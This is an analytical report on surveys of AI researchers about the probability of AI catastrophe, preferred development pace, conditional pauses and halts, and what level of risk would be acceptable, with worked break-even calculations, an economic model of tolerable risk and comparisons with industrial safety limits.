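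The same pattern appears across regions. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median answer of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who took theirs in North America or Europe. But they also gave extremely good outcomes a median probability of 15%, compared with 10% for the North American group. People who think catastrophe is more likely may therefore expect AI to change the world drastically, for better or worse, and it isn't obvious what pace they would prefer.

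Respondents who said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about how machines smarter than people would affect society also gave higher estimates. Their median on the extinction questions was 9%, against 5% for those who had thought about it little or very little. A table in the preprint that shows a much wider gap on the outcome question must contain an error. The table has 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, but the preprint also reports a median of 5% for both groups on that question, which is impossible if most of the first group answered above 10%.

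Thinking about the risks may raise people's estimates, or people who already worry about AI may think about it more. Grace and colleagues caution that they can't separate these two explanations. If thinking does raise estimates, the typical researcher's estimate might rise as the subject gets more attention, but we can't infer that she would also want slower progress. Between 2023 and 2024, estimates of the chance of catastrophe rose slightly, while the share of researchers who wanted slower progress stayed at about a third. The two surveys sampled different people, so we can't tell how any individual's views changed.

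### More safety research

Researchers who worry about AI can ask for more safety research instead of a slowdown. Support for more safety research changed little over three survey rounds, from 68% in 2022 to 70% in 2023 and, according to Portfolio, 72% in 2024.

This support may partly reflect concerns other than extinction, because ESPAI defines safety research broadly, as any AI research whose main aim is to minimise potential risks rather than to improve what AI systems can do. The question's examples include work on existential risk, but also making machine-learning systems easier to interpret, proving mathematically that software behaves as intended, and developing policies that spread the benefits of AI. In 2023, half of the respondents saw an additional example about detecting and reducing bias, which made no measurable difference to their answers.

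Some respondents wanted more safety research for reasons other than a high estimate of the risk. In 2023, 70% wanted more of it but only 57.8% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so at least 12% wanted more despite a lower estimate. The share who wanted more safety research also rose by about 20 points between 2016 and 2023, while the median estimate for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%. Over the same period, the median for extremely good outcomes fell from 20% to 10%, so researchers may have become more interested in safety because they had less confidence that AI would go very well.

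Some of the researchers who expect a high risk but don't want a slowdown are probably hoping that safety research will deal with the problem. But 28% of the 2024 respondents did not want more safety research, and the 17% from the earlier calculation could all be among them. The totals prove only that at least 23% of respondents both gave a catastrophe a 10% chance or more and wanted more safety research.

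Researchers who take a danger seriously don't always want more work on it now. Grace and colleagues summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that from advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% of respondents called this problem very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Some may think it will be easier to solve once more advanced systems exist.

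### Do the questions presuppose the threat?

All these comparisons rely on the risk estimates, which some AI researchers think are worth very little. When the 2023 results produced headlines about a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity, several of them objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had read the questions and declined to take part. He argued that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. He also objected that some questions told respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He said people could use almost any answer to such questions to support an alarming conclusion. In his view, most respondents were not analyzing the risk carefully.

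Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey but later regretted it. He complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen or what the AI could do. He said such vague scenarios distract people from problems that AI is already causing.

Katja Grace replied that it is important for at least one survey to find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She expanded on this in October 2025, in AI Impacts' defence of its methods, noting that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. If that were true, the public would have a good reason to relax, but even rough guesses from thousands of researchers are enough to show that it is false. She added that governments have to guess about the future, since any decision to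 hurry a technology or regulate it carefully depends on a guess about its benefits and harms.

Grace's reply is a good reason to ask the question, but not to rely on the exact numbers, which she herself recommends treating as rough estimates. Rough estimates are enough to refute a claim that researchers are unconcerned. They are less reliable for the calculation above, which depends on how many people gave answers above or below 10%.

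The survey's results partly test these objections. Dietterich's complaint about assuming HLMI applies to the outcome question but not to the extinction questions, which produced higher estimates. Van Erven wanted a mechanism, and the one question that named something like one, human inability to control AI, had the highest mean. But a more detailed scenario might have lowered the estimates if it had made respondents consider each step that would have to occur before humanity died out.

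Dietterich's broader point, that asking about extinction makes it seem more plausible, is harder to test. Respondents were free to answer 0%, and on the outcome question 42% gave an answer below 5%. But Portfolio describes another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question with no suggested answers. This is compatible with ESPAI's results, because someone can see a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something more likely or closer. It does suggest that most researchers aren't thinking mainly about extinction when nobody brings it up.

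Many of ESPAI's respondents seem to share some of the critics' suspicion. In 2023, about 55% said people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. They may have been thinking of public fears rather than their own, since close to half of respondents gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance.

It is also not entirely clear which catastrophe respondents were estimating. AI Impacts widened the question beyond extinction to include outcomes that would effectively end human civilisation even if some people survived. It acknowledges that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability, since a number of respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. Headlines about a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity are therefore misleading. A researcher thinking mainly of disempowerment may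 also disagree with one thinking of extinction about whether slower progress would help.

The most worrying evidence about wording is an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which two groups of college graduates gave estimates that differed by a factor of nearly a million. The group with the lower estimates first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. If ESPAI's format inflated answers by the same factor, a median of 5% would correspond to a belief of about 1 in 20 million.

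AI Impacts thinks a distortion this large is unlikely. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would presumably write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10%, 25% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant a tiny number. AI Impacts adds that it knows of only one experiment that found such an effect, and that people who have thought a lot about AI, and have probably compared it with other unlikely dangers, don't give lower estimates.

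The argument about whole numbers shows that respondents weren't simply rounding up, but not that their beliefs were stable, because comparing AI with lightning may change what a person believes as well as how she writes it down. The evidence from people who have thought more about AI is also weak, because worry may have led them to think about it. AI Impacts could settle much of this by giving a random group of its own respondents the lightning example and the "1 in X" format.

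In 2024, 51% of researchers gave a risk of at least 10%. That share would have to fall to 34% for the overlap between high risk estimates and no wish for a slowdown to disappear, so a third of those researchers would need to have a true estimate below 10%. Changing the question within ESPAI moved the share by about 13 points in 2023, and a shift of that size would shrink the overlap but probably not eliminate it. An effect as large as the one among college graduates would remove almost everyone from the high-risk group, and it would then be unsurprising that most researchers don't want AI to slow down.

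## Have researchers said what probability of catastrophe they would accept?

No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers for the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would still want development to continue. ESPAI asks how likely a catastrophe is and how fast AI should advance, but not how much risk respondents would accept. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence has asked about an acceptable risk-benefit profile without specifying a number, and the surveys that do ask for a number polled the public.

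### The questions that come closest

A think tank has come closest to asking experts this question directly, in a survey of people who work in national security. *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports on a project that began in October 2025 with support from the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The survey had 111 respondents, including current and former civilian officials, military officers, and academic or technical experts in AI, cyber security, nuclear policy or defence strategy. Almost all (93%) had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Some may also do AI research, but the think tank didn't choose them for that.

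According to the institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above their own limit for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. In an interview, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mariami Tkeshelashvili instead said that over half put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at or above the level they consider acceptable. These descriptions aren't equivalent, because officials might want the United States to stop racing for the lead at a level of risk they would accept from slower, shared development.

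Neither description gives the threshold. Suppose one official thinks the risk is 2% and would accept 1%, while another thinks it is 40% and would accept 30%. Both belong to the 61%, although the second would accept thirty times as much risk. The result suggests that many people who work on national security think AI has already reached their limit. Even if the institute had drawn its 111 respondents at random, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points.

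*Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on an effective altruism forum, asked readers, "At what P(doom) is it unacceptable to develop AGI?" The median answer was 1%, but only five to seven people responded. They were not a sample of AI researchers, and many people in the effective altruism movement worry about existential risk. Readers' median estimate of the risk was 15%, so the typical participant apparently thought AGI was far too dangerous to build. But one person set the limit at 80%, and with so few answers the median could easily have been different.

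A commenter on the forum rejected the question, arguing that naming an acceptable probability means saying what share of the world's population you are willing to kill in expectation, and that nobody may decide alone to gamble with everyone's lives. The person who wrote the polls replied that by this standard even a 0.01% risk is monstrous, since it means about a million expected deaths. He asked whether the commenter would also count the billions of people who might die without AGI, and whether a United Nations vote would make the gamble permissible. They disagree about whether failing to save people is as bad as killing them, and about who has the right to consent to a risk that everyone shares. A researcher who answered "zero" in a survey might share the commenter's view rather than think AI is useless.

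Respondents would also need to know which catastrophe the question means, because someone might well accept a 5% chance of losing $100 billion but not a 5% chance of extinction. About 80% of the 21 people who answered the forum's question on definitions didn't count human disempowerment as doom, whereas ESPAI's questions include it if it is permanent and as severe as extinction. The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* raised its threshold for catastrophic financial harm to $100 billion because this better fitted experts' intuitions.

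### Why a preferred pace isn't a limit

We can't infer what probability of catastrophe researchers would accept from their answers about pace. They choose a pace by comparing two ways of developing AI, but to set a limit on risk they would have to compare developing AI with not developing it.

Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the probability of catastrophe at the present speed, and *p*<sub>0</sub> the probability if progress slows down. *L* is the loss in a catastrophe, and *D* is the expected cost of the delay, such as deaths that earlier medical advances would have prevented. The expected loss is *p*<sub>1</sub> × *L* at the present speed and *p*<sub>0</sub> × *L* + *D* with slower progress. Slowing down is therefore better when

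(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) × *L* > *D*.

The break-even risk reduction, *D*/*L*, is the fall in the probability of catastrophe at which the gain from slowing down equals the harm from delay. Whether slowing down is worthwhile depends on how much it would reduce the risk, and two people who agree about *p*<sub>1</sub> may disagree about that.

For example, Asha and Tom both put the risk of human extinction at 10% and count only the 8 billion people alive today. Both think advanced AI would save 20 million lives a year, so a two-year delay would mean 40 million more deaths. Their break-even reduction in risk is 40 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.5 percentage points. Asha thinks two more years of safety research would cut the risk from 10% to 8%. That would save 160 million lives in expectation, four times as many as the delay would lose, so she wants slower progress.

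Tom thinks researchers can't learn much about controlling advanced systems until they have built them. He expects the delay to cut the risk only to 9.8%, which would save an expected 16 million lives but lose 40 million. If he also thinks getting advanced AI two years sooner would save 40 million lives and add only 0.2 percentage points of risk, he should want faster progress.

Elena thinks the risk is only 1%, but that most of it comes from a few known faults. She thinks two years of work would fix them and cut the risk to 0.3%. By the same arithmetic, the delay would save 56 million lives in expectation, so she wants to slow down even though her risk estimate is a tenth of Tom's.

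All three could still accept the same maximum risk. Let *B* be the expected benefit of having advanced AI rather than never having it, leaving catastrophe aside. AI is worth developing as long as *p* × *L* is less than *B*, so the highest acceptable probability is *B*/*L*. If Asha, Tom and Elena all expect AI to save 1.6 billion lives in the long run, they would all accept a risk of up to 20%.

Someone who wants slower progress in order to reduce the risk must think the risk is higher than her break-even reduction (0.5% for Asha), because slowing down can't remove more risk than there is. Her preference gives no information about *B*, and therefore none about her limit.

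*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) comes somewhat closer to measuring what risk people would accept, because its questionnaire offers a halt. Respondents estimate how likely AI is to cause human extinction "in the next decade or two", then choose whether society should accelerate AI progress, maintain the current rate, slow down or take an indefinite pause. If a respondent answers 10% and chooses the pause, meaning that AI progress should never resume, then 10% is more than she would accept. But her limit could be 9% or 0.01%, and if she takes "indefinite" to mean "until it is safe", she may only be choosing a long delay.

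### What the break-even point depends on

Delay reduces risk only if people use the time well. Asha's two-point reduction comes from extra safety research, so it would disappear if safety research slowed down too. Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue during a delay. *Quick polls on AGI doom* asks participants to consider this background risk before they set a limit. If this risk is 0.1% a year and advanced AI would end it, a two-year delay adds 0.2 percentage points, which cancels the whole reduction Tom expects.

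It also matters who slows down. ESPAI's respondents had to assume that everyone does. If only American companies slowed down, Asha might expect the risk to fall by 0.3 points instead of 2, or even to rise because a less careful developer took the lead. But the delay would also cause fewer deaths, since companies elsewhere would still develop the new medicines. If these arrived six months late instead of two years late, the delay would cause 10 million deaths and the break-even reduction would be 0.125 points. A reduction of 0.3 points would still justify slowing down.

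Some people oppose a temporary pause because they fear it will become permanent. On Asha's figures, developing AI at the present speed is worth an expected 800 million lives (1.6 billion saved minus 10% of 8 billion). Developing it after a two-year delay is worth 920 million, and never developing it is worth nothing. She should therefore oppose the delay if she thinks it has more than about a 13% chance of becoming permanent. Someone with a lower limit would worry less about a permanent pause, because she would lose less if AI never arrived.

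The number of people counted can change the result more than anything else. Tom considers only people alive today. If he also counted future people whom extinction would prevent from living, *L* might be a hundred times larger. The harm from a two-year delay would hardly change, since most of those people would live long after it. His break-even reduction would fall to 0.005 points, so the 0.2-point reduction he expects would be more than enough for him to want slower progress.

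But concern for future people can also raise the risk that someone will accept. The forum participant who accepted 80% was thinking mostly of disempowerment, and believed that humans might still do well under AGI and that AGI's spread through the universe would have some value. He worried that a permanent pause might prevent any sentient beings from settling the universe. He still wanted developers to pause once they reached AGI, to reduce the risk before going further. Neither a question about pace nor one about acceptable risk would by itself show that he tolerates a very high risk but prefers a slower pace.

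### A limit from an economic model

Economists can calculate the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe from assumptions about what people value, without surveying anyone. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate it for a "benevolent social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who wants only to maximise human welfare. The planner chooses between two futures. In one, people keep control and consumption grows by 1.75% a year, close to the historical rate. In the other, AI that does every economically valuable task better than people takes over the main decisions, and growth rises to 30%. Growiec and Prettner think growth that fast requires a takeover, because human decision-making would slow everything else down.

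In the simplest version, the takeover causes immediate extinction with probability *p*, and otherwise brings lasting prosperity. If *W*<sub>0</sub> is total welfare without a takeover, *W*<sub>A</sub> is total welfare in the prosperous future, and extinction has a value of zero, the planner is indifferent when *W*<sub>0</sub> = (1 − *p*) × *W*<sub>A</sub>. The highest tolerable probability is therefore

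*p** = 1 − *W*<sub>0</sub>/*W*<sub>A</sub>.

To calculate welfare, Growiec and Prettner convert consumption *C* into utility with the formula

*u*(*C*) = (*C*<sup>1−θ</sup> − 1)/(1 − θ)

and add up utility over all future years, discounted by 3% a year. The parameter θ measures risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility for ever. When θ is above 1, utility has a ceiling of 1/(θ − 1), which no amount of wealth can exceed. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which they consider realistic given empirical estimates of how individuals behave.

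The middle column of the table shows their results. The last column applies the same equations with a lower starting level of consumption.

| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest tolerable risk, as published | Highest tolerable risk if people today consume 100 times the survival minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
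| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

In the preferred case, the planner would accept a risk of at most 0.28%. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028%, but its table and discussion both support the higher figure.) The 0.28% limit is far below the ESPAI medians of 5% and 10%, though the figures aren't directly comparable. It is a risk of extinction given that AI has taken over, while the ESPAI respondents' estimates allow for the possibility that AI never takes over and cover severe disempowerment as well as extinction.

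Small changes in θ can have large effects because θ determines whether utility has a ceiling. Without one, a world of 30% growth is vastly better than the present one, and the planner will take a big gamble to reach it. The planner has little to gain if there is a ceiling and people are already close to it.

The conclusion that almost no risk is tolerable depends on where one sets the survival minimum as well as on risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum a person needs to survive, the point at which utility is zero. Their published limits fit a present level of about 47,000 times that minimum. An average American consumes roughly $47,000 a year, so the survival minimum would be about one dollar a year. At that level of consumption, with θ at 1.5, people already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility. If they consumed only 100 times the minimum,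 they would have 90%, and the tolerable risk would rise from 0.28% to about 6%.

A more patient planner may tolerate more risk or less, depending on θ. With θ at 1, cutting the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the tolerable risk from 45% to 88%, because the planner gives more weight to a distant future of boundless wealth. With θ at 1.5, the same cut lowers the tolerable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. In that case, even slow growth eventually brings people close to the ceiling on well-being, so AI only gets them there sooner, which matters less to a patient planner.

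Growiec and Prettner also consider risks that come later. If extinction were certain, the planner in the preferred case would accept the takeover only if humanity survived at least another 196 years. If the yearly risk kept rising, even quite slowly, as the economy grew, the planner would never accept the takeover.

Their other calculation also shows that a limit on risk differs from a preferred pace, because the planner finds a 10% risk acceptable but, like Asha, still wants a long delay. With θ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, but would accept a risk of up to 45% if there were no way to reduce it. The model's equations also imply that this planner would wait about eight years for advanced AI if the wait removed the 10% risk entirely.

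Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that a single parameter in their model represents both aversion to risk and willingness to wait for consumption, though the two may differ in real people. They leave out the possibility that AI would reduce deaths from disease or protect humanity from other catastrophes, which would raise the tolerable risk. They point out that a few political leaders or company heads will probably make the real decision, and that these people may be unusually willing to gamble. Their estimates of risk aversion come from economic behaviour, so the 0.28% figure is what a planner with certain values ought to accept and isn't evidence of what AI researchers would accept.

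### Limits that regulators set

Regulators of dangerous industries do set numerical limits, usually as a rate. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which oversees workplace safety in Great Britain, sets its limits on an individual's risk of death per year. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it suggested upper limits of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk for society's benefit. The HSE regards 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth.

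*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives comparable figures for other industries. In aviation, the limit is 1 in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

HSE treats whether a risk is acceptable and whether to reduce it as separate questions. A company may continue to run a risk below the upper limit, but it must still compare the benefit of reducing that risk with the cost. This is similar to the break-even formula, except that HSE weights the comparison in favour of safety. A survey of AI researchers could do the same by first asking for a limit, then asking what they would give up to further reduce a risk already below it.

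These numbers can't be applied directly to extinction. They are yearly rates, while a question about AI may concern a single event or a whole century. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 1% over 100 years. ESPAI's median estimate of 5% within 100 years corresponds to about 1 in 2,000 a year, five times HSE's upper limit for the public. But this comparison treats a risk to everyone at once as if it were a risk to one person, and the two differ greatly even when each person's chance of dying is the same.

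If 8 billion people each faced an independent 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, about 800,000 would die each year and the rest would survive. A 1 in 10,000 annual risk of extinction has the same expected number of deaths, but extinction would leave no survivors and no later generations. Growiec and Prettner note that people may reasonably accept more risk to their own lives than humanity should accept to its existence, because the species can recover from individual deaths through reproduction. In addition, HSE's limit for the public applies to people exposed to a particular hazard, and HSE never meant it as a risk to impose on a whole country or the world.

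HSE does have a stricter standard for large accidents. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an event that killed all 8 billion people would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. Natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes almost certainly pose a greater risk than that already, so this limit would rule out a technology that made humanity much safer overall but carried a tiny risk of its own.

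Nobody could check whether AI met such a limit, because there are no past human extinctions to count and experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ enormously. Aircraft engineers, by comparison, can test components, count failures over millions of flight-hours and learn from crashes. There is also no single regulator that can decide how much risk of extinction the whole world should bear, whereas an industrial regulator has legal authority over a plant and the people near it.

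In ordinary risk management, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept before it judges whether a particular risk is acceptable. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers of the most capable AI systems mostly use capability thresholds instead of probabilities. For example, a company may promise extra safeguards if a model can help a novice build a biological weapon, without stating how likely a catastrophe would then be or what probability would make the company stop.

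## When do experts support a pause or a halt?

Experts seem more willing to stop AI development after someone finds a specific danger than to stop it now and wait for proof of safety. In a 2023 survey, specialists in AI safety and governance broadly agreed that a company should pause when it finds dangerous capabilities in a system. In a survey published in March 2025, about 70% of AI researchers opposed halting research on AGI until people can fully control it. The two surveys covered different kinds of experts, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

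### A pause after tests find a danger

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) asked experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what AGI labs should do. AGI labs here are companies trying to build AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One statement was that a lab should pause development if it finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

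Schuett and colleagues invited 92 leading experts from AGI labs, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. *New Survey*, an announcement from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), names 33 of them. The 55% response rate is far above ESPAI's, but Schuett's team chose these people for their expertise in safety and governance, so their answers are a poor guide to what the thousands of authors in ESPAI would say.

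On average, the respondents agreed with all 50 statements, and a majority strongly agreed with 28 of them. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the highest average was 1.9, for assessing risks before releasing a system and for testing it for dangerous capabilities. Pausing after finding dangerous capabilities was a little more controversial. It was not among the five statements with the highest averages, and at least one of the 51 respondents disagreed with it. Nobody disagreed with seven of the statements, including the one about testing for dangerous capabilities.

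A condition like this can win over people who oppose a general slowdown. Tom, the hypothetical researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, opposes a two-year delay. He expects it to cut that risk by only 0.2 percentage points, which would save 16 million lives but lose 40 million.

Suppose Tom's 0.2-point reduction in risk comes from a single possibility. He thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will have a dangerous capability, in which case two years of work would cut the risk by 2 percentage points. If it doesn't, he thinks the delay would achieve nothing. If developers pause only when tests find the capability, the pause still saves 16 million lives in expectation (10% × 2% × 8 billion). But it now loses only 4 million lives (10% × 40 million), because there is a 90% chance of no delay. Tom should support this pause, although his estimate of the risk and his values are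 the same as before.

The rule could be worthwhile even if the tests caught the capability only half the time, since it would still save 8 million lives and lose 2 million. False alarms could change Tom's mind, because each one would lose 40 million lives and save nobody. With perfect detection, the rule would save a net 12 million lives by his estimates, so he should support it unless he thinks the chance of a false alarm is above 30%. The calculation assumes that a pause after the discovery works as well as a delay beforehand, which would be wrong if the system could do serious harm before anyone tested it.

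Support for a conditional pause is therefore weak evidence of support for slower progress in general. It also doesn't mean that anyone could carry out the pause. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that staff at AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary.

### A halt until people can control AGI

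The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society for AI researchers, asked its community about a halt with a very different condition in a survey for its Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America.

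*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports that 77% of respondents to the AAAI survey put designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of "the direct pursuit of AGI", which 23% preferred. The shares add up to 100%, so either there was no neutral option or AAAI left neutral answers out.

The Decoder reports that 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* describes the condition as having methods for *fully controlling* the systems. Respondents could answer differently depending on the condition, since a reliable way to shut a system down is a safety mechanism but gives much less than full control. If they were considering full control, their opposition is weak evidence about whether they would accept a halt with a more modest goal.

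Many of the 77% who put an acceptable risk-benefit profile first must also be among the 70% who opposed the halt, though the two answers may look contradictory. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% of them gave both answers (77 + 70 − 100), which is most of the 77%.

These answers are consistent, because someone can think safer design deserves more money and attention than AGI without wanting AGI research to stop. The two questions also set different standards for safety. A risk-benefit profile can be acceptable with some remaining risk if the benefits are large enough, but full control leaves almost no room for risk. A researcher willing to trade risks against benefits therefore has a reason to choose the acceptable profile and reject the halt.

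The likely length of the halt matters too. Elena, the hypothetical researcher who puts the risk at 1%, supports a two-year delay. But on her figures, even a halt that removed the entire risk would save only 80 million lives in expectation. Since each year without advanced AI leads to 20 million more deaths, she should oppose a halt that she expects to last more than four years. She wants slower progress, but she would probably vote against AAAI's halt. For Tom, the same calculation gives a limit of 40 years.

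Many of AAAI's respondents seem to expect that making AI trustworthy will take a long time. About 60% disagreed that either factuality (not producing false statements) or trustworthiness would be solved soon. In its chapter on ethics and safety, the panel asks whether anyone can formally verify that a system meets safety requirements, or whether this is "hopeless in the age of neural networks". It also lists the early warning signs of AI escaping human control as an open question. If researchers can't yet say what losing control would look like, they will struggle to agree that they have full control, so a halt that ends only when they agree could last indefinitely.

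Some respondents may have opposed the halt because they think AGI is far away. O'Donovan and colleagues quote another AAAI result, that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. For someone who thinks AGI needs new ideas, halting the search for them means giving up knowledge now to prevent a distant danger. A more worried researcher could reply that an early halt is easier to enforce, but someone who expects decades of warning won't find that persuasive.

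Researchers can also oppose a halt because they prefer other measures. Among those who answered AAAI's questions on ethics and safety, 72% supported technical research as a way to make AI safer and 61% supported regulation. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024 and found that 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. They also cite a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, 41% of whom saw both high risks and high benefits. People who see both have reason to want careful design and to dislike an open-ended halt.

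The AAAI figures are less precise than a sample of 475 suggests, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose AI reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). Most of the published percentages on ethics and safety are consistent with 160 people answering, about a third of the sample. If between 31% and 55% of respondents chose the AGI questions, about 147 to 261 people answered them. The 70% majority against a halt would then have a margin of error of 6 to 7 points, so it would still be a clear majority.

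Self-selection could matter more, because people who chose to answer questions about AGI may be unusually excited about it or afraid of it. AAAI warns about this kind of bias in its chapter on embodied AI. Many of the students and academics presumably hoped to work on AGI, but they had less to lose financially from a halt than staff of companies trying to build it.

### Slowing down without a condition

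O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, with no condition attached, whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten respondents disagreed and 29% agreed. The rest, about three in ten, took neither side.

The four in ten researchers who rejected "as quickly as possible" did not necessarily want AI to slow down. Someone who likes the current speed could also reject it, since developers could usually go faster with more money or fewer safety checks. The 29% who agreed did not necessarily want a large speed-up either. On ESPAI's five-step scale, only 15.6% chose "much faster" in 2023. Some of the 29% may have meant that nobody should hold AI back, rather than that governments should push it forward.

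The survey is larger than ESPAI, but a smaller share of the people invited took part. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to 99,516 AI preprint authors and offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The final analysis includes 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

Cybernews polled far fewer people, 103 researchers, about the pace of frontier AI on 1–9 October 2026, but it included a pause among the answers. Playtech reports that 39.2% wanted slower development, 15.7% a temporary pause and 25.5% the current pace. These percentages match whole numbers of people if 102 answered the question.

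| Answer | Share | Number of people, if 102 answered |
|---|---|---|
| Slow development down | 39.2% | 40 |
| Pause temporarily | 15.7% | 16 |
| Keep the current pace | 25.5% | 26 |
| Other answers | 19.6% | 20 |

The remaining 20 people must include anyone who wanted faster development. They may also include some who were undecided or wanted a permanent halt.

Sandle writes that more than half favoured "slowing or stopping" frontier development. That figure appears to combine the 40 people who wanted it slower with the 16 who wanted a temporary pause, who together make up 54.9%. Only about one in six chose the pause. Playtech mentions no condition for starting or ending it, so some of the 16 may have imagined a few months and others a decade.

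Even if Cybernews had drawn these people at random, the margin of error would be about 10 points on the 54.9% and 7 points on the 15.7%. The true share in favour of slowing or pausing could then be from about 45% to 65%, so the poll doesn't show that a majority of researchers hold this view.

Recruitment is a bigger uncertainty. The participants worked in fields ranging from AI alignment to planning and autonomous systems, and 44% were in Europe, 26% in Asia and 21% in North America. But neither Playtech nor Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports how Cybernews found the participants or how many others it asked. If it posted a link on social media, for example, people worried about AI may have been more likely to click. The timing could have had a similar effect. Alliancy notes that the results came amid rising tension over AI safety, after the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly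 resigned from Anthropic and spoke of fears that humanity could disappear before the end of the decade.

Some evidence suggests that the Cybernews respondents weren't unusually worried. Alliancy reports that more than four in ten of them saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 41% saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years. The comparison is rough, because Cybernews had few respondents and may have meant something milder by "catastrophe". But if the two groups saw similar risks, higher risk estimates can't explain why 55% of the Cybernews group wanted to slow down or pause, compared with 35% of ESPAI respondents who wanted slower progress in 2023 and 34% in 2024.

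That gap is also too large for sampling error alone to explain. Opinion may have moved since ESPAI's last round in December 2024, but the difference in the questions' scope probably matters. ESPAI's question covered all AI projects, including the respondent's own, while Cybernews asked only about frontier systems, which a handful of companies build. A university researcher who works on medical imaging could ask those companies to slow down without giving up any of her own work.

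The Cybernews results also suggest that some respondents want to slow down even though they think catastrophe is fairly unlikely. If "more than four in ten" means less than half, at most 51 of the 103 respondents gave a catastrophe a 10% chance or more. But 56 wanted slower development or a pause, so at least five of them either gave a lower estimate or skipped the risk question. They may have been worried about something else. When all respondents were asked for the greatest danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose human misuse of AI, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and 28.2% chose structural effects, such as the concentration of power in a few companies. Only 20.4% chose misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their designers didn't intend.

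### Comparing the answers

The table describes the questions in summary form and includes ESPAI's 2024 round for comparison.

| Survey | Condition | What respondents judged | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | A lab finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities | The lab should pause development | Agreement on average; at least one of 51 disagreed |
| AAAI, 2025 | Lasts until people can fully control AGI | Halting AGI research | At most 30%; 70% opposed |
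| AAAI, 2025 | None | Putting an acceptable risk-benefit profile ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI | 77% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | None | Developing AI as quickly as possible | 29%; about 40% disagreed |
| ESPAI, 2024 | None, but any change affects all projects equally | Somewhat or much slower AI progress over five years | 34% |
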